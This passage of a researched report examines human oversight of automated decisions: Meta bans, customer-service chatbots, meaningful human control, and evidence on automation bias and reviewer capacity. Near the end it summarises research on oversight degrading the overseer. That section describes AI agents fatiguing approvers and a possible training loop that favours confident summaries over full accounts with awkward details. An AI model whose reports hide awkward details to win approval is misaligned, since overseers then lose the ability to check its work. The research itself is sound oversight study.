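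Most of these users think that software judged their appeals as well as their accounts. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) likewise reports that the only way to appeal is often more AI. The speed of the rejections makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* says that Meta pledges to look at an account when its owner appeals, which could mean review by a person or a program. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that the board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, expressed "due process concerns" about the bans in June 2026.

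The bans have continued. In October 2026 Meta blocked the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump, and then apologised. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that critics accuse Meta of censorship because the bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. A collection of complaints can't show whether these groups fare worse than others, because that requires a count of all bans.

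It is just as hard to say how many bans are mistakes. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images involving children. Many of these presumably belonged to real abusers, and the authorities were pressing Meta to act. But if, hypothetically, the company was right 99% of the time, it would have wrongly accused 6,350 people of something very serious. Meta has admitted wrongly removing some Facebook groups but denies there is a wider problem. Nearly 60,000 people have signed a petition against the bans, though not all of them were necessarily banned themselves.

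Publishing the overturn rate for bans would help, but the figure would have the same weakness as an insurer's overturn rate. EU rules let users take a dispute with a platform to an independent body, but those who do are likely to be the most persistent, so we can learn little about other users' cases from theirs.

### What chatbots fail to resolve

In October 2026 New York City proposed requiring businesses that use automated customer service to offer a way to reach a person. Samuel Levine, the city's consumer commissioner, said companies had hidden behind technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, according to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. The business site Under30CEO reports that the city supported the proposal by stating in its press release that chatbots resolve 17% of billing disputes and 58% of returns or cancellations.

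The figures come from Gartner (2023), the research firm's survey of 497 customers between December 2022 and February 2023. ChatGPT had only come out at the end of November 2022, so very few of the chatbots in the survey can have used the kind of language model that companies use now. The figures also don't quite measure what chatbots resolve, because Gartner counted everyone who had used a chatbot at some stage. An employee may have settled some of the disputes later by telephone, and others may have stayed open because an employee said no. The survey was small, so each percentage is probably based on a small number of cases.

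Still, the gap between the two figures is believable. A return normally follows a fixed rule, and a program can check the date and send the label. In a billing dispute, someone has to accept that the company's record might be wrong. Some of the customers were presumably mistaken about their bills, though, and may have called a dispute unresolved because they disliked a correct answer. Steven Fulop, who heads a New York business group, asked how anyone is to decide whether a chatbot has solved a problem, according to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026). He was objecting to the city's rule, but his question also applies to the statistics, because a company that counts every chat not handed to staff as a success will include the people who gave up.

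Gartner (2024) surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023 and found that they fully resolved only 14% of their problems through self-service, and only 36% of those they described as "very simple". Self-service includes more than chatbots, so these figures don't cover chatbots alone.

Better technology has not made company chatbots more popular. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March of that year and found that 7% had used one for their latest problem, about the same as the 8% three years earlier. Only 27% were willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience, and 87% considered access to a human essential. But a companion release from July, also Gartner (2026), found that customers were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool as the company's own, and that use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year. Gartner's analyst thinks part of the trouble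 is that many company chatbots can answer questions but can't act on a customer's account. Such a chatbot is in much the same position as Ben's adviser at the job centre.

Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that access to human agents will help customers much if the agents have to follow a script or lack the authority to fix anything, according to the National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. A complaint to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supports his view. One agent told a customer who had disputed a card transaction by chat that the bank would open a case and credit the money within 48 hours. A second agent admitted that the first had never opened the case, then made the same promise. When the customer reached a third agent, he was sure that this one would fail too.

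### When customers can't leave

HotNews.ro's *„Nu am cont. Cum să mă loghez?*, which retells that complaint from a CFPB report, also cites an estimate that a company saves about 70 cents each time a chatbot keeps a conversation away from an employee. This allows a rough calculation of when competition should protect customers. If a company earns $50 a year from each customer (an invented figure), sending 1,000 customers to the chatbot saves $700, so the company loses money over the year only if more than 14 of them leave because of it.

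Competition should therefore work fairly well against a chatbot that annoys everybody, but much less well against one that rarely fails but does serious harm when it does. If the chatbot seriously harms one customer in a thousand and she leaves, the company loses $50 and is still $650 better off.

Some people can't switch to another company. Americans don't choose the company that collects their mortgage payments or the credit bureau that keeps their record. One man in the HotNews.ro article couldn't switch either because, by his own account, he had never been a customer. When he tried to tell a debt collector that he didn't owe the money, the telephone robot asked for details of an account that didn't exist, and the chatbot told him to log in.

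People can choose between insurers but find it hard to compare them. They can see the premium in advance, but they learn how an insurer treats claims only when they fall ill. In the UnitedHealth case, the patients say they overpaid for their plans because of the company's conduct, which they could hardly have checked before they joined. An insurer also has little reason to seek a reputation for generous nursing care, since that would attract the people who need the most of it. Medicare pays insurers more for sicker members, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

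Leaving a social network means losing the contacts and the audience that made it useful. Cheryl Gilson, who runs a small printing business in Massachusetts, told Boston 25 News that she had been shut out of Facebook since 2024 and had lost several thousand dollars in sales as a result. She could advertise elsewhere, but she can't take with her the customers who look for her on Facebook. Users whom Meta has already banned also can't put pressure on the company by threatening to leave.

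Publicity sometimes helps more. TechRound reports that Meta restored several accounts after the BBC raised them with the company, and a gym owner in Pennsylvania got her pages back with the help of a local television station. But publicity is a poor substitute for an appeal because journalists can take up only a few cases, and it didn't help the man whom Meta banned again hours after the BBC's call.

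## What is meaningful human control, and can an institution have it?

The nurse in Tammy Dobbs's case could not change the result, and Cigna's doctors, if ProPublica is right, barely looked at patients' claims. Both cases lacked what campaigners against autonomous weapons call "meaningful human control", a term philosophers later defined more exactly. Applying their definition to a benefits office takes some work because it came out of a debate about soldiers and machines.

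### From weapons to a general definition

In 2013 the British government assured parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36, a small British campaign group, replied that the assurance meant little unless the government explained what kind of control it had in mind. The group called for meaningful human control over each individual attack. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense.

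The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on among diplomats, perhaps because they could agree to it without agreeing on what it meant. The Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control what they do if they act from a decision process that is their own and that would respond to good reasons to act differently. On this theory, a driver who would brake for a child is in control even on an empty road, but loses control by falling asleep, even if the car stays in its lane.

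Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived two conditions from this, and a system must meet both. Tracking means that the system demonstrably and verifiably responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software lie between the people and the result. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

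Neither condition requires a human in the loop. Software that could act on Ben's bank statement would meet the tracking condition better than his job-centre adviser did.

Tracing, as they define it, also doesn't require that the person who understands the system has the power to change it. In an institution, that person can easily lack this power, as Sandra Palmen did when her superiors at the Dutch tax authority did not act on her memo. It therefore makes sense to strengthen the condition for institutions by requiring that somebody who understands the system can also change it.

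### Whose reasons should count?

In an army, orders and the laws of war determine, at least formally, which reasons count, and the chain of command determines who answers for a mistake. The target isn't expected to help correct it. A benefits office differs on all three points. Legislators want it to relieve poverty, limit spending and deter fraud, and these aims can conflict in a single case. Policy staff, a software contractor, a caseworker and a manager each do part of the work, so it is less clear who answers for a mistake. The claimant is outside the organisation but may hold the only document that shows the decision is wrong.

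The tracking condition therefore depends heavily on which human reasons count as "relevant". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the example of an intermediary that assesses claims for insurers. The insurers want to pay fewer claims, so the intermediary tells both the algorithm's designers and the human assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The software and the staff then respond to human reasons, but those reasons are the insurers'. If this counted as meaningful human control, such control would do little to protect policyholders.

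In a public office, the legislature has the strongest claim to control, since it decides who is entitled to what and voters can replace it. But statutes are general, so somebody has to interpret them. Software that followed Dutch childcare benefit law as the courts interpreted it until 2019 would have been as harsh as the officials were.

The official knows more about the individual case and can see when a rule produces a result nobody wanted. But knowing the case can also mislead an official, as when the girl who could sew got a smaller student grant. An official's reasons should count only if they serve the purpose of the law.

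The facts a citizen can prove are reasons to pay her, and so is the harm that a delay would do her, but her wish for the money is not. It is probably sensible for the law to determine what entitles a person to help, for her evidence to determine whether she meets that standard, and for an official to decide the cases in which the rule would defeat its own purpose. This won't settle every conflict. When a legislature deliberately writes a harsh rule, a system that tracks the legislature's reasons will be harsh, and an official who softens the result is arguably taking control away from the voters.

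### A test for one benefits office

The two conditions, and the extra requirement of power, can be turned into questions about a real office. A Dutch city is a good case because outsiders have examined both its software and the people around it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues studied Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and gives caseworkers a recommendation. The city, which they don't name, lists Avola in its public register of the algorithms it uses, and stresses there that Avola makes no decisions and that the caseworker has the final say.

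The researchers used a method from safety engineering called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats accidents as failures of control. Older methods focused on broken parts or careless operators. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as the wrongful denial of a benefit, and then maps who controls whom and who reports back to whom. The analyst then looks for points where someone might act wrongly or not at all, and works out how that could lead to a loss.

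Eight people took part: four from the municipality, two from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. Six of them annotated and extended the map in workshops. None was a caseworker, a claimant or a developer of Avola, and the failures are scenarios the researchers constructed. The study can therefore show where a correction might get stuck, but not how often that happens.

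One scenario starts with out-of-date personal data, a problem that someone from the ombudsman's office raised. Suppose the residents' register still lists a woman's former partner at her address, and Avola recommends refusing her claim because of his income. Her caseworker can overrule the recommendation, but he might trust Avola because it uses no statistical guesswork and, as he sees it, simply applies the law. A participant from a civil society group suspected that time pressure would also discourage disagreement. Quality assurance staff check whether departures from the recommendation are justified, so agreeing is probably less work.

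If the woman complains, the municipality passes her complaint to her caseworker, who missed the error in the first place. He may well correct it once she explains about her former partner, but the correction might not go beyond her file. De Troya and colleagues read the city's assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights. It showed that nobody tracked error metrics, on the grounds that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The city can hardly know that errors are marginal if it doesn't count them. The company that built Avola receives incident reports, but participants couldn't tell whether these covered wrong decisions about people or only technical faults.

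She could go to the ombudsman next. He might want to know how the developers had translated the law into rules, but the assessment mentions "legal tests" without describing them. The researchers conclude that he might be unable to respond properly to her complaint. This seems a little too pessimistic, because the municipality has to cooperate with his investigation, so he could ask for the tests. The poor records would more likely delay him than stop him. A lawsuit would be harder, because she would need evidence of wrongdoing, and the register confirms only that the city carried out its assessments, without giving the findings. Participants thought few ordinary citizens would manage a freedom of information request.

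| Question | What the study suggests about this office | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can a relevant fact that the software lacks change the decision? | The caseworker may depart from the recommendation, but colleagues check departures | Yes, if he notices |
| Does a correction also reach the software? | Nobody counts errors, so a pattern may go unseen | Doubtful |
| Does somebody understand the system and its effects? | Legal experts validate the rules, but nobody has figures on wrong results | Partly |
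| Does somebody answer for it to the people affected? | Aldermen, the city's senior politicians, approve it and report to the council | Formally |
| Can somebody who understands it change it? | The official in charge of Avola commissions its maintenance | Yes |

The office has people with the power to change Avola, but they lack the information to know when they should. This is fairly easy to fix, and the city could start by counting the recommendations that caseworkers reject and the complaints that succeed. The problem is also much milder than those in Australia or at the Post Office. The researchers found no evidence of rights violations, and the city would probably not have let them read the assessment if it had something to hide.

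### What the data protection authorities look for

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it decided by itself. The EDPS would therefore probably not accept the register's statement that Avola makes no decisions. The denials of automated decision-making by HMRC and the Dutch interior minister would hardly meet that standard either.

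The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The reviewer needs a means of intervening, the information to judge the output, the agency to overrule it, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer is trying to protect the people affected. Polish job centres show how a reviewer can have the means without the agency. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers could officially override it, but they were overworked and had no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

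Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had published its own criteria for consultation six months earlier, in March 2025. Their narrower purpose was to help organisations tell when a person's involvement is substantial enough that a decision no longer counts as "solely" automated under EU data protection law. The draft covers the human reviewer, the technology, the process and governance, and it deals better than the EDPS's paper with the small facts that software misses. An empty address field may look suspicious until a reviewer realises that the person has a protected address. A warehouse worker whom an algorithm marks as an underperformer may have been at the dentist. Reviewers should be able to add such facts, correct the data and sometimes contact the person.

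The Dutch draft also puts more emphasis on timing. A reviewer who receives a finished result has less influence than one who gets some of the information and draws the conclusion. In one of its examples, a manager sees at once that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has shown him how to change anything in the system, so he is only slightly better placed than Ben's adviser.

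Both bodies want reviewers to have time, training and real authority, and worry about automation bias. The EDPS puts more weight on outside checks, such as regular audits and a second reviewer for critical decisions. It also describes a proposal by Laux (2023) for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that reviewers will make mistakes and have their own interests. Organisations would therefore rotate reviewers, involve several people in each judgement and let courts examine the arrangement.

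The Dutch examples mostly illustrate tracking, one of the philosophers' two conditions, since they concern facts that ought to change a result. Both papers concentrate on the person who reviews single decisions and contain less about who repairs the system afterwards. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) fills some of this gap. In it, the EDPS asks whether an institution investigates the root causes of failures, offers an appeal, and lets operators suspend the system altogether, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026).

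The Dutch data protection authority completed its guidance after the consultation, as Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) confirms. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) dates the final version to 23 July 2025. The draft's four chapters are now four "pillars", and the guidance says organisations should monitor how often reviewers override the system. Digital Policy Alert describes the guidance as a set of requirements, which makes it sound stricter than it is. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the authority presents it as practical help and acknowledges that it doesn't settle what counts as a "decision" or when one affects a person "substantially".

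### How much control is enough?

All of these conditions come in degrees. A system can respond to most relevant reasons or to very few, and a reviewer can have ten minutes or ten seconds. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concedes that no amount of time is right for every decision. Without a threshold, almost any office with a reviewer can claim meaningful control, and critics can always dispute the claim.

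A vague concept can still be useful. Courts apply the idea of reasonable care without a number, and 1.2 seconds is clearly too little time to judge a medical claim, even if no one has set an exact threshold. Offices that fall between the clear cases are harder to judge, and the obvious statistic, how often reviewers override the system, doesn't help much. As DLA Piper points out, a very low override rate may mean that the system is excellent or that its reviewers rely on it too much.

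An override rate can look healthy even when the reviewer is adding errors. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 20 wrong. Two reviewers each override 20 decisions, a rate of 2%. The careful reviewer overrides the 20 wrong decisions, which leaves no errors. The careless one overrides 20 correct decisions, which leaves 40 errors, the original 20 and 20 new ones.

Planting errors on purpose is more informative. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reports that the Dutch draft recommended such "mystery shopping" tests, in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading data or results and sees whether they notice. An office that planted 50 errors could count how many its reviewers caught. A regulator could then set a minimum catch rate, higher for a disability benefit than for a parking permit, so that people could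 debate the required rate instead of the definition of "meaningful". The minimum would be somewhat arbitrary, and the test would work only if the planted errors resembled the real ones.

### The manager who takes the blame

Someone named as responsible can also be blamed unfairly. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The car's crumple zone protects the driver, but the operator, as a "moral crumple zone", protects the technology by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447. Confusing instruments and automation played a large part in both, but much of the blame fell on the operators and pilots.

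An office could meet the tracing condition on paper by writing a manager's name in a register. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that respondents to the Dutch consultation saw this danger. They warned that errors often result from wider organisational choices, and that involving a reviewer can make the system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account. They also described "policy washing", in which an institution builds a political decision into its technology and nobody later takes responsibility for it.

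But a scapegoat doesn't really meet the condition, because the named person has to be in a position to understand the system and, in the stronger version, to change it. If Avola wrongly refused hundreds of claims, it would be unfair to blame a caseworker who saw only his own files, and more reasonable to ask why the aldermen approved a system without seeing any error figures. One respondent wanted large organisations to appoint a senior person to be responsible for the whole process. That would help if the person could pause the software and received regular reports on its mistakes.

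This shows why scapegoating is unfair, but it won't stop an institution that wants to do it. The usual remedy, which the EDPS favours, is to examine how the whole organisation let a failure happen before blaming the operator. That is good advice for most errors, but taken too far it leads back to Arendt's rule by Nobody. An inquiry that examined only systems would have let off the two corrupt officials in the Robodebt affair.

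### Control by officials and control by the people affected

An office could pass the whole test and still leave claimants without recourse. Its managers might understand the software perfectly, respond to the legislature's reasons and be able to change the rules within a day, yet decide that everything was working as they intended. Meaningful human control is the institution's control over its system, whereas recourse belongs to the person affected by its decisions. People sometimes get recourse even when the institution has little control, as the subpostmasters did when a court examined Horizon.

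Defenders of the concept can fairly reply that claimants shouldn't control decisions about their own benefits, just as litigants shouldn't write their own judgments. A claimant needs her evidence to count, and the tracking condition covers that as long as the relevant reasons include hers. The EDPS would go further and give the people affected a say in how organisations design and use such systems. They might have raised the problem of former partners and old addresses before Avola refused anyone, but having a say in the design would do less for someone whose problem nobody had foreseen.

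The ombudsman's staff in the Avola study were uneasy about the exercise for a related reason. One remarked that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. The other said that ombudsmen care more about how a decision affects the citizen than about how the system works. An office could keep the map and address this concern by also testing planted errors from the citizen's side. It could have volunteers apply with a known mistake in their records, tell them to complain as an ordinary claimant would, and record how far each of them gets.

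## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

In studies, human reviewers catch some of a system's errors, but they also follow bad advice, reject good advice and add mistakes of their own. An office could soon learn how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some in its own files. Until offices do this, most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give people a program's advice and watch what they do with it, and from one American county that let researchers study what happened when its software malfunctioned.

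### Risk scores in the laboratory

American courts use risk scores to help decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail, and much of the early research tested how people respond to these scores. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, summarises an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019). Participants who saw an algorithm's recommendation made more accurate predictions than a control group but significantly less accurate ones than the algorithm alone, so giving them the final say lowered accuracy on average. With the advice, participants wrongly rated fewer black and white defendants as risky, but among high-risk defendants its effects differed by race.

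Some people hardly use such advice. In another experiment covered by the review, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) found that participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's. Neither result transfers easily to a real court or benefits office, because participants know only a few facts about a stranger, fewer than a judge would, and can hardly notice what the algorithm missed. In one trial, judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, though this doesn't show whether they improved on the tool in the other 30%.

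Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether people trust an algorithm more than they trust a human adviser. Participants judged teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm and others believed it came from a human expert, but both groups followed it about equally. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias, though their test does not rule out that people trust both kinds of adviser too readily.

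In a second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Reviewers who do this would be least useful to the people who most need them. But the pattern did not appear in a third experiment, conducted with 1,345 civil servants soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination, so it is unclear how they behave in ordinary times.

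### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors in real work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that searches public records and scores, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child will be removed from home or become the subject of another call. Cases with the highest risk of removal also carry a "mandatory screen-in" label, and workers need a supervisor's approval to drop one.

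A fault in the database queries then turned some of the program's inputs into zeros, so staff saw some wrong scores. The county was open about this. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with staff's decisions in 11,802 referrals.

Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent nearly 60% of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Their suspicions were often justified, since more than half of the underestimated cases they sent on led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

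They were worse at noticing when a score was too high. Staff investigated 66% of cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled by mistake. They did not follow the label blindly, since they dropped 43% of the wrongly labelled cases even though dropping each one needed a supervisor's approval. But the difference between 66% and 57% is modest, and there was no such clear pattern below the highest scores. Hotline staff presumably fear missing an abused child more than troubling an innocent family. Their difficulty in noticing scores that are too high matters for benefits, because a false accusation of fraud, like those MiDAS produced in Michigan, is also an overestimate of risk.

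Many of the scoring errors were small, and the recalculated score is only an estimate, so a worker who investigated a wrongly labelled case did not necessarily make a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't vary the conditions to see what had helped. They think it mattered that staff could hear the call and look up the original records, which often still contained the correct information. Staff also had time to look, and they had learned the job before the program was introduced.

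### A program that favoured men

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy would stop a discriminatory program. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants for jobs and loans. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to pay back. The researchers trained two versions of a program to predict the results: a "fair" one that ignored gender and nationality, and a "generic" one that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one version, and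 earned more if an applicant they picked did well. Those who got the generic version knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals were no more likely to follow the fair version of the system than the generic, discriminatory one. Those who chose without the system tended to favour women. Those with the fair version showed no such preference, and those with the generic version discriminated against women. The generic version also biased choices against Italians, and the fair version did not reduce bias by nationality.

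Gaudeul and colleagues say they found algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a program's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the program rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals picked the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. They still absorbed some of the program's prejudice, so a high override rate doesn't show that reviewers are filtering out discrimination.

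The Commission's own account of the study (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim, but its results apply more to ordinary managers than to trained overseers, because it paid the professionals for picking applicants who performed well and gave nobody the job of preventing discrimination. Ordinary managers are often the only overseers a company has, though. The 13 participants who joined follow-up interviews and workshops put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the system.

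### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can make a reviewer act wrongly or fail to act. For example, a caseworker might stop a payment because the software flagged it as fraud, even though payslips in the file show otherwise. A caseworker might also ignore an obvious problem because the software raised no alarm. The second error is harder to detect because no one has a reason to reopen the case.

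It is difficult to prove that automation bias affected a particular decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. In hiring, for example, people disagree about what a fair result is. The paper argues that expert testimony is the only workable kind of proof for now.

Anchoring is a related problem. People who see the system's answer before forming their own view tend to stay close to that answer. Reviewers may also look mainly for reasons why the answer is right, particularly if the system usually is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people judging the output of an AI that was usually but not always correct, and concludes that giving such people meaningful help is difficult.

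Earlier research discussed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people rely more on software when they are short of time or the task is complicated. Overriding the software also tends to take more work than accepting its result. In Allegheny County, reviewers had to ask a supervisor. Some managers in the Polish job centres banned overrides altogether. Even without a formal penalty, overriding is riskier for the reviewer, because she can blame the software if she approves a wrong result but not if she overrides a correct one.

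Reviewers can also lose the skill of spotting errors. Caseworkers learn roughly what an award should be by calculating awards by hand, so one who has only ever approved them may not notice an absurd figure.

The professionals in the Commission's experiment showed that people don't always defer too much to automated systems. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this depends on the type of task. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, where there is a fact for the human to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of human behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. If that pattern holds, a benefits official would be more likely to accept a wrong earnings figure than a wrong prediction about a claimant, even though the earnings figure is much easier to check.

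### Ten reviewers and ten thousand decisions

Even careful reviewers can't catch errors in cases they have no time to read. In a made-up example, a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 200 of them wrong. Checking every decision properly, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,667 hours a day. That would require about 208 reviewers working eight hours each, and an office that automated to save money is unlikely to hire that many.

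If an organization hires ten reviewers, each has about 29 seconds per case. If they catch 30% of the system's 200 daily errors, they correct 60 decisions, and the other 140 go through with a human's approval on record.

Hurried reviewers also wrongly change some of the 9,800 correct decisions. If they change just 1% of these, they create 98 new errors while removing 60, and the office would make fewer mistakes without them. They reduce the total number of errors only if they wrongly change fewer than 60 correct decisions, or about 0.6%. This becomes harder as the software gets more accurate, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to get wrong.

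The ten reviewers could instead spend ten minutes on each of 480 cases and leave the rest unreviewed. The table assumes that they catch 80% of errors at that pace, and that a warning system can pick out 480 cases containing half the errors. It does not count correct decisions that they wrongly overturn.

| What the ten reviewers check | Time per case | Errors among those cases | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
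|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 cases | 29 seconds | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 480 cases chosen at random | 10 minutes | About 10 | About 8 | About 192 |
| 480 cases that a warning system flagged | 10 minutes | 100 | 80 | 120 |

Choosing cases at random corrects very few errors, though it is good for estimating how many there are. Flagging works best here, but only because of the assumption about the warning system. If the flagged cases contained fewer than 75 of the 200 errors, the reviewers would catch more by rushing through every case. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, as well as on how competent they are, but its experiment covered one task and one model and did not observe any reviewers.

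*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the use of AI to find payment errors in American food assistance. In its baseline, the AI flags 80% of the errors it is able to detect, and human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Checking the flagged cases would bring 17 jurisdictions down to a target error rate if reviewers corrected only 60% of those errors, and 21 if they corrected all of them. Varying the AI's detection rate from 60% to 100% gives the same two numbers, so in this model better reviewers help about as much as better software. Combining the flags with ordinary review raises the totals to between 24 and 27, because ordinary review can find errors the AI missed. These success rates are assumptions, and nobody observed real caseworkers achieving them.

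### Does overseeing make people worse at it?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. A machine takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch it and handle the unusual cases, which tend to be the hardest. But the operator used to stay in practice and know what was going on by doing the routine work. As the machine improves, she has to intervene less often and is less prepared when she must.

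*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone overseeing an agent has more to follow than someone checking a score, because the agent makes plans, uses tools, changes files and writes explanations, all faster than a person can read. It also stops to ask for permission, often so many times that users begin to approve without looking, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

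Human review may also create a feedback loop without anyone intending it. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on human approval, and a tired reviewer approves a confident summary more readily than a full account with awkward details. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training favours confident summaries. The next reviewer then has less to examine, and the developer learns even less from the approvals.

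This position paper reviews other people's research and contains no new experiment. Much of the evidence it cites is solid enough. People do accept wrong suggestions, and experienced programmers who supervise coding agents have been found to take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Other evidence is more preliminary, including programmers' own accounts of boredom and a study that measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI.

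The main claim goes further than this evidence. Many of the studies concern people who used AI for their own work, such as writing an essay, and someone who stops writing essays may well get worse at it. It doesn't follow that someone who checks other people's benefit claims all day gets worse at checking them, since checking is also practice. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months, plant errors in their cases, and compare them with colleagues who still decided some cases unaided. The feedback loop is also plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and don't show that it has occurred.

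The Allegheny County findings are compatible with Bainbridge's argument. The staff who caught the wrong scores had learned to judge calls without a program, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. If they don't, an office's reviewers could catch errors reliably for years and their replacements could then catch far fewer.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while the plan is still unfolding. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. They have a stronger reply to those who rely on better explanations. Explanations can be wrong, people seldom read them closely, and a fluent one may itself anchor a reviewer's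 judgement.

The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose don't depend on the strongest version of the claim. Reviewers could record their own decision before they see the system's, so that it doesn't sway them. They could also regularly do some cases without AI, take breaks, and rotate between tasks. Errors planted among the cases would show when a reviewer's attention is slipping. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse. If missed errors count against a reviewer's pay, she may start rejecting anything that looks odd, which would improve her score on the planted errors but also make her reject correct decisions.

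### Green's case against oversight rules

If reviewers are unreliable, requiring human review may do more harm than good. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. He argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can do the oversight required, and so give the public a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the reviewer. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer.

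HMRC and the Dutch interior minister both pointed to a member of staff when they denied that decisions were automated. It is less clear that having reviewers makes an agency more likely to adopt a bad system. Robodebt and MiDAS both began with hardly any human review, so an agency doesn't always need reviewers to justify a bad system.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that any human oversight it relies on will work. The public or its representatives then review the justification, and the agency can adopt the system only if they approve. Under this proposal, Arkansas would have had to justify taking decisions about home care hours away from nurses before its algorithm cut anyone's hours.

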